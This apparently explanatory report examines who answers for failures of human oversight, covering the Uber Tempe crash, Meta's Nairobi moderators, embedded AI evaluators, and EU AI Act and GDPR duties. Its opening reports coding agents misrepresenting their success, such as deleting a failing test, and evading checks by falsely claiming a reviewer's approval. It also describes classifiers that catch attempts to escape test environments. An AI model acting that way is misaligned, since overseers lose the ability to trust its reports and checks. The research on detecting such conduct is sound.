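Ordinary users can review an agent's work more simply by reading its final report, but the report may be wrong or leave out serious problems. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation, in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. In around 2 percent of sessions, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent announced that it had converted a set of tests to a new format, but it had deleted one that it could not get to work. A similar share of sessions contained severe cases of agents evading checks, for example by falsely claiming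 that a reviewing agent had approved a change.

Anthropic has also built checks that act before harm occurs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because that test was supposed to use real websites. In its October report, Anthropic said it had turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

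## The Tempe crash and Facebook's moderators: who answers when oversight is shared

Anthropic designed and ran the test that produced the false murder tip, and kept the logs, so it was clear which company was responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when several people or companies each control part of a system. Prosecutors charged one employee over a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, although her company's decisions had also contributed to it. In Kenya, Meta has argued in court that it did not employ the people who moderated Facebook for it.

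### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel as safety driver, responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs and cameras. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

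| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; expects no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle; still expects no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
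| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; detects an emergency but holds off braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

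When the system detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and needlessly, and it relied on the driver to step in meanwhile. But the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching the maximum permitted force would have taken 1.4 seconds. Only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the system detected the emergency.

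Vasquez had looked towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times in the previous three minutes. Over the whole trip, she looked there for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting, which would probably have been enough to avoid her or hit her more slowly.

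### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber set them to switch off whenever its system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the braking system could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its standard system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but tests by the British research centre Thatcham Research also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to run both systems together.

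Uber's test cars had once carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. In autumn 2017 the company gave both jobs to the driver. It said a new tablet had made recording easier, and that having one person per car let it run more cars. The change also removed a colleague who could have helped watch the road and might have objected to the driver using a phone.

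A camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. It usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so it could easily have missed others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

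The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against inattention, and blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. The division testing the cars had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.

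### One prosecution

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor who reviewed the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a company. She did not explain her reasoning. Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms, but a civil settlement does not rule out criminal charges.

In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court can later reclassify as a misdemeanour (LAist).

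Because of the plea, no jury heard the dispute over what Vasquez had been doing. Her lawyers had argued that she was only listening to the programme and was looking at work messages on a company phone. But soon after the crash, she had told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, the company phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using Uber's tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction at the time.

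### Moral crumple zones and many hands

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, protecting the technology's reputation. The operator had limited control over what happened but bears responsibility that belongs partly to designers, managers and regulators.

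One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, the operators were relying on a misleading reading, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters.

When many people contribute to a bad outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, when writing about public officials. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Programmers, executives and others had all contributed to the failures.

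The technicians who ran the Therac-25 did not become a moral crumple zone. Elish suggests that this was partly because the public learned of the accidents slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign that the machine was malfunctioning except patients' reports of pain. She expects operators to be blamed when an accident gets immediate publicity and they appear to have been able to prevent it.

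The Tempe crash met both conditions. Within days the public could watch footage of Vasquez looking down just before the impact, and the city's police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. The NTSB's first account of the software failures came two months after the crash, when the public already had a simple explanation.

Uber's side of the case resembles the problem of many hands. In separate decisions, the company disabled the Volvo's braking system, delayed its own, removed the second person from the car and left the cameras unwatched. Each decision had a practical reason and might have been tolerable if the other protections had stayed in place. Perhaps no single engineer or manager intended, or even knew, that an inattentive driver would become the only effective safeguard. This does not excuse the company, which could have assessed the decisions together, but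 it makes it harder to identify a person who should stand trial.

Vasquez fits Elish's idea less well, and there is a good argument that she was rightly held responsible. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered jaywalking pedestrians, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and knew about the phone ban. She had a clear view, a steering wheel and a brake pedal, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had to interpret misleading instruments. If she was watching television, it is hard to call that an honest mistake by someone trying to do an impossible job.

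Vasquez controlled her own attention, but she didn't control how much the car's safety depended on it, and Uber should have expected some drivers to stop paying attention. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people monitor automation badly, especially when failures are rare. Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times. Seventy-three uneventful trips would have led any driver to think the car could manage alone, and the company had already caught other drivers using phones.

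So both can be responsible, and blaming one does not reduce the other's responsibility. Elish's idea is most useful here as a warning about the result. One employee received a criminal sentence, while the company that had made the other decisions faced no charges. Uber did lose permission to test in Arizona, and later rebuilt its safety organisation.

### Facebook's moderators in Nairobi

Uber employed both Vasquez and the people who had removed the other safeguards, whereas Meta divided Facebook's moderation in East Africa between itself and a contractor. Meta wrote the rules on what people may post. Its classifiers, programs that estimate whether a post breaks a rule, removed some posts automatically and sent others for human review. From 2019 many of the reviewers worked in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company that hired, paid and managed them. They used Meta's systems to judge posts,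 including videos of killings and sexual abuse, against Meta's rules.

In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama. He alleged that Sama had recruited people without telling them what the work involved, underpaid them, given them too little psychological support, and dismissed him for trying to organise his colleagues. TIME magazine had reported that some moderators took home as little as $1.50 an hour.

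Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop moderating content and cut about 260 jobs. A group of moderators, eventually about 185, sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor that was taking over the work. They alleged that the redundancies were unlawful and that Majorel, on Meta's instructions, had refused to consider former Sama moderators for jobs. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. The diagnoses were part of the moderators' own evidence, and the people he assessed had volunteered.

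Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company that did not trade in Kenya. It also said that it had not employed the moderators and that it required its contractors to provide good pay and support. Sama denied mistreating its workers and said it had offered them counselling and fair wages and had followed Kenyan law on redundancies.

Kenya's courts have rejected Meta's attempts to be removed from the cases. The labour court ruled in February 2023 that Motaung could sue Meta in Kenya, and in April that the larger group could too. In a provisional ruling that June, a judge treated Meta as the moderators' main employer and Sama as its agent, because the moderators did Meta's work on Meta's systems and to Meta's standards. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals on jurisdiction without deciding whether the allegations were true,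 so both cases could go to trial.

A third case concerns people whom moderation failed to protect. Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, was murdered in November 2021 after Facebook posts named him and made accusations against him. His son Abrham says he reported the posts and Facebook did not remove them in time. Abrham, another Ethiopian and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of promoting hateful posts through its algorithm and employing too few moderators in Nairobi for the region's languages. Meta says it forbids incitement and invests heavily in removing it. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case.

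A moderator, like a safety driver, is the last person who could have stopped the harm. But a moderator who wrongly leaves up a post has no say over which posts the software sends for review, what the rules are, or how many colleagues speak Amharic. Meta is the obvious defendant for those decisions. On pay and working conditions, Meta can argue that Sama was the employer, and Sama can argue that Meta controlled much of the work. If a court accepted both arguments, moderators with a valid complaint could have nobody to bring it against.

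### Ways to make someone answerable

Naming an overseer is the simplest remedy, but it was not enough in Tempe, even though Vasquez, the named overseer, had the power to stop the car. Uber had nobody in an equivalent role for the decisions that made safety depend so heavily on her. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. A separate safety chief with authority to keep the cars off the road could have asked what would happen if a driver looked away for five seconds. After the crash, Uber created an independent safety department, put a second person back in each car, and installed a camera system that sends an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

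Records help establish who did what, but they need to cover managers as well as operators. Uber's data allowed investigators to track Vasquez's gaze and the system's classifications almost moment by moment. But the company could not show how often supervisors had checked the driver videos, because it kept records only when they found a violation. The driver's failure was therefore much easier to prove than her supervisors'. It would have taken very little effort to record who approved the removal of each safeguard, when they did so, and what they expected to replace it.

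In Kenya, the question is whether a company keeps its duties when it outsources work. There is a strong case that it should remain responsible for what it controls. If Meta controls the rules, software and performance targets, Sama cannot make the work safe alone. But making Meta solely responsible would give Sama less reason to treat its staff well. Joint liability avoids this by letting workers claim against either company and leaving the two to divide the cost. The EU's AI Act also assigns separate duties to the provider and the deployer of a system.

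Outside inspection can find problems that a company has overlooked or would rather not publish. Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan before testing with a driver in the car, and it still had no such requirement when the NTSB published its report 20 months after the crash. Pennsylvania had set up a voluntary permit scheme by then. All six companies that applied had to supply more documents or explanations before they got a permit.

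### Assessors inside the AI laboratories

AI developers have begun to give outside testers access before a serious failure occurs. Until recently, these testers usually saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while the company is still developing it or using it internally. Many of the risks also depend on the company's procedures, which testers cannot learn about by examining a finished model.

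On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving staff of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six people received company equipment and a place to work. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

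METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot check the reasoning that depends on it.

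OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access, but the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

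Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo considers essential.

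Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

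That is also the main weakness of both companies' arrangements. The NTSB investigates under a mandate from Congress and could publish the car's log, whereas an AI developer chooses its assessors and negotiates what they may see. By 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so.

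## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, whereas evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies agreed to let them in. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) to build it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system (the deployer) to appoint suitable people to oversee it.

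As of December 2026, neither duty applies. The EU postponed both in summer 2026, and the first systems must now comply by December 2027.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, so software that reads mammograms can be high-risk.

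The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle law. It also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. If a European insurer used a code-matching program like Cigna's PxDx, whether the Act applied would depend on the disputed question of whether such a program is AI.

A company cannot avoid the rules for high-risk AI by adding a human to the process. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines still treat such a system as high-risk, because human involvement changes neither its purpose nor the area in which it is used. Some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

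### What the overseer must be able to do

The Omnibus, the law that postponed the duties, left the wording of Article 14 alone, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

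- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 requires providers to "enable" oversight, so a provider can comply by giving overseers the information and controls they need, even if the overseers later approve everything without looking. In that case the deployer might be at fault, but not necessarily the provider.

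The clause on automation bias is unusual because few laws name a psychological tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the clause is misdirected. It requires providers to make it possible for people to be aware of the bias, but people over-rely on software partly because of how it presents its output and partly because of their working conditions, which the deployer controls. The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan also suggested that awareness may not help much.

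### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a name. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

This rule requires a unanimous vote of two reviewers. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches and correctly confirms 90 percent of true ones. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 4 percent of the false matches (0.2 × 0.2) and only 81 percent of the true ones (0.9 × 0.9). The rule protects innocent people but misses some correct identifications, which is reasonable when the alternative may be a wrongful arrest.

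The protection depends on the two reviewers checking each match "separately", as the Act requires. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the pair will confirm 20 percent of false matches, the same as one reviewer alone. The Act's preamble allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, and suggests that an automatic record of both checks may be enough. Such a record would show that two people confirmed the match, but not that they judged it independently.

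The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of this technology, so the rule's practical effect depends heavily on how often legislators use the exception.

### The deployer's duty to appoint someone

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also:

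- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them
- tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them.

The Act does not define "necessary". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a stricter test from Sterz and colleagues (2024), under which an effective overseer needs power, knowledge, self-control (so must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Articles 14 and 26 cover power and knowledge in some detail. Fatigue and motivation could come under "support", but neither article mentions workload, time per case or performance targets.

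Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. The researchers told them that university regulations required a human to check the grading. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each.

Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade wrongly. They also wanted a clearer idea of their job. The workshops were small and did not measure which approach caught the most errors, but they suggest that just appointing overseers and giving them cases to review is a poor way to start.

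### The new dates

The change came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
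| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before its deadline is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. An employer could therefore keep using an older hiring program for years without being subject to these duties.

The Omnibus also softened a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The Omnibus did not weaken the stricter duty to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems.

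### Guidance and standards

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Authorities presume that a system complies with the Act if it meets a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU requested and listed in its Official Journal. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one standard as published, which covers providers' quality management.

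The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. It sorts oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. It covers testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. It also has clauses on overloaded overseers, systems that work too fast for any human to intervene, and keeping the two reviewers of a biometric match independent.

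If these clauses stay in the final version, they could answer some of the criticism of Article 14. But DIN describes the draft as primarily for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so it may have less influence on how much time an employer gives its overseers. On 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for the standards bodies to work more openly.

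Official guidance is incomplete too. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies decide whether a system is high-risk, but are not binding. The target for the final version is the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already has a guide to Article 14.

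### When a human's role is too thin to count

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already covers some of these decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of credit.

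Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. Otherwise, organisations could avoid these requirements by adding any human involvement at all. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

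In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion about Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a harder version of the problem in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

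This left her with nobody who could explain the decision. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but said it had made no decision, and the bank that made the decision did not have that knowledge. The Court resolved this by treating the score itself as an automated decision whenever the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. On those facts, SCHUFA was itself responsible under Article 22.

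The ruling did not ban credit scores, since an exception might apply. It also did not define how strongly someone has to rely on a score. A lender who refuses 99 of 100 people with poor scores probably relies on the scores strongly enough, but a lender who refuses 70 might not.

A real human decision takes a case outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it leaves all the provider's and deployer's duties under the AI Act in place. To comply with both laws, an employer has to make sure that someone really decides and that the system and the workplace allow them to decide well.

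Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed allowing automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a human could have made them. National governments settled their position on the wider package of data protection changes in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing article applies in the meantime.

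### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Chen, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials are free to disagree with the software, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

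He argues that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, which is to notice an algorithm's mistakes and correct them without adding their own. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt, because an agency that could not defend an algorithm on its merits can point to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame that official, who becomes a moral crumple zone.

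Green argues that requiring "meaningful" oversight does not solve the problem, because nobody has shown that the usual measures, such as training and explanations, reliably make people good at oversight.

He would put the burden of proof on the agency instead. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. Without that evidence, the agency could not count the overseer as a safeguard.

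Producing the evidence is difficult. An agency could plant errors in a batch of test cases and count how many its staff correct. If they catch 16 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 percent, so the agency would need a much larger test. The errors would also have to be about as rare as in real work, because people miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. And staff would have to judge the cases at their normal speed, preferably without knowing it was a test.

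### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has produced some of the most relevant evidence for Green's first step. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants used a system that discriminated, and others used one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

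Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system led to choices with less gender bias, although participants' own biases still affected their choices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The participants in the experiment were professionals who could reject any recommendation, the power that Article 14 guarantees. Making the system fairer did more good than having a person check an unfair one. However, the experiment covered only people who make individual decisions, not technicians who compare results across whole groups.

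### Replies to Green

High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality and accuracy as well as human oversight, and Article 14 presents oversight mainly as a way to deal with the risks that remain. This weakens the criticism that the law uses humans to excuse flawed systems, at least if authorities enforce the other requirements. The criticism still applies if a provider calls a remaining risk acceptable because a person oversees the system.

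Green's first step is also too sweeping if it means that oversight never works. Screeners in Allegheny County noticed wrong scores, and Swedish radiologists worked well with AI. But both groups had their own evidence and a reason to look at it, so these cases support his demand that an organisation show its oversight works before relying on it.

Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers are fallible. It borrows six principles from democratic government, which has long experience of limiting the damage unreliable officeholders can do. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and make important decisions together. Their powers would be limited, courts could review their actions, and the process would be open to outside scrutiny.

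These principles address a problem that a better screen or a training course cannot fix. If one tired recruiter approves everything, a colleague who reviews some of the same cases, or who takes over the role after six months, might notice. But groups can share biases, and two recruiters with the same targets may make the same mistakes. Green's question therefore applies to Laux's proposals too, and someone would have to test whether they lead to better decisions.

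Gaube and colleagues offer a more practical tool, a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and how. An organisation first describes the task, the system and its known weaknesses. For each layer of oversight, it then records what overseers monitor, how they assess risks, when they should intervene and what they can do. It must also list ways the oversight itself could fail, such as a dashboard that shows old data. The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

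A completed template would give an inspector much more information than a job title. It could show, for example, that an overseer who is supposed to stop a system has no access to the controls. But the template describes a plan, and an organisation could fill it in perfectly even if its oversight catches no problems. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that the legal requirements are hard to turn into measurable criteria.

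### The articles applied to a hiring system

Suppose a software company sells a program that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A supermarket chain buys a new version in 2028 and receives 2,000 job applications. One recruiter has 20 hours to decide whom to interview, or 36 seconds per application. The software company is the provider, the supermarket chain is the deployer and the recruiter is the overseer.

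| Task | Who is responsible | In this case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the system's limits and output | Provider | The manual warns that scores are less reliable for people with foreign qualifications | Nobody has to check that the recruiter understood it |
| Enable awareness of automation bias | Provider | A warning appears above the score | No duty in Article 14 to measure whether recruiters over-rely on scores |
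| Make it possible to override or stop the system | Provider | The recruiter can invite someone with a low score; a manager can switch scoring off | Overriding may still take more effort than agreeing |
| Appoint a competent overseer with authority and support | Deployer | The chain names and trains the recruiter | No minimum time per application |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk | Deployer | An analyst compares the scores of different groups | Article 26 sets no schedule or threshold |
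| Keep logs | Deployer | The chain stores scores for six months | The logs may not show whether the recruiter opened the CV |
| Tell applicants about the system | Deployer | The application form mentions the scoring | Applicants may not learn how much the score counted |
| Judge each case and override wrong scores | Overseer, on the deployer's behalf | The recruiter reads CVs and decides | The Act gives the recruiter no right to refuse an impossible workload |

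The chain might think it complies by naming the recruiter. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as evidence of oversight and assume this is enough. A chart would not show whether 36 seconds is long enough to read a CV, or what happens to recruiters who fall behind.

The recruiter also cannot be expected to catch discrimination alone. Suppose the program rejects 40 percent of women and 30 percent of equally qualified men. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16 percent of the time even if the program treated both sexes equally, so a recruiter who kept count could not be sure. With 1,000 of each, chance would almost never produce it. The analyst could therefore find the problem, but only if someone in the chain is assigned to look and can lawfully use data on applicants'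 sex.

If the recruiter invites everyone who scores above 60 and rejects everyone else, the chain is probably making solely automated decisions under the GDPR, even if the recruiter formally has the final say. The SCHUFA ruling would not necessarily make the software company responsible as well. SCHUFA produced scores as its own business, but this company may be processing CVs only on the chain's instructions, in which case the chain remains responsible under data protection law.

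Under the AI Act, the authorities can fine the software company or the supermarket up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties, with lower limits for small firms. The Act provides no fine for the recruiter, but Articles 14 and 26 do not prevent the supermarket from disciplining the recruiter for missing an error they had little chance of seeing in 36 seconds.
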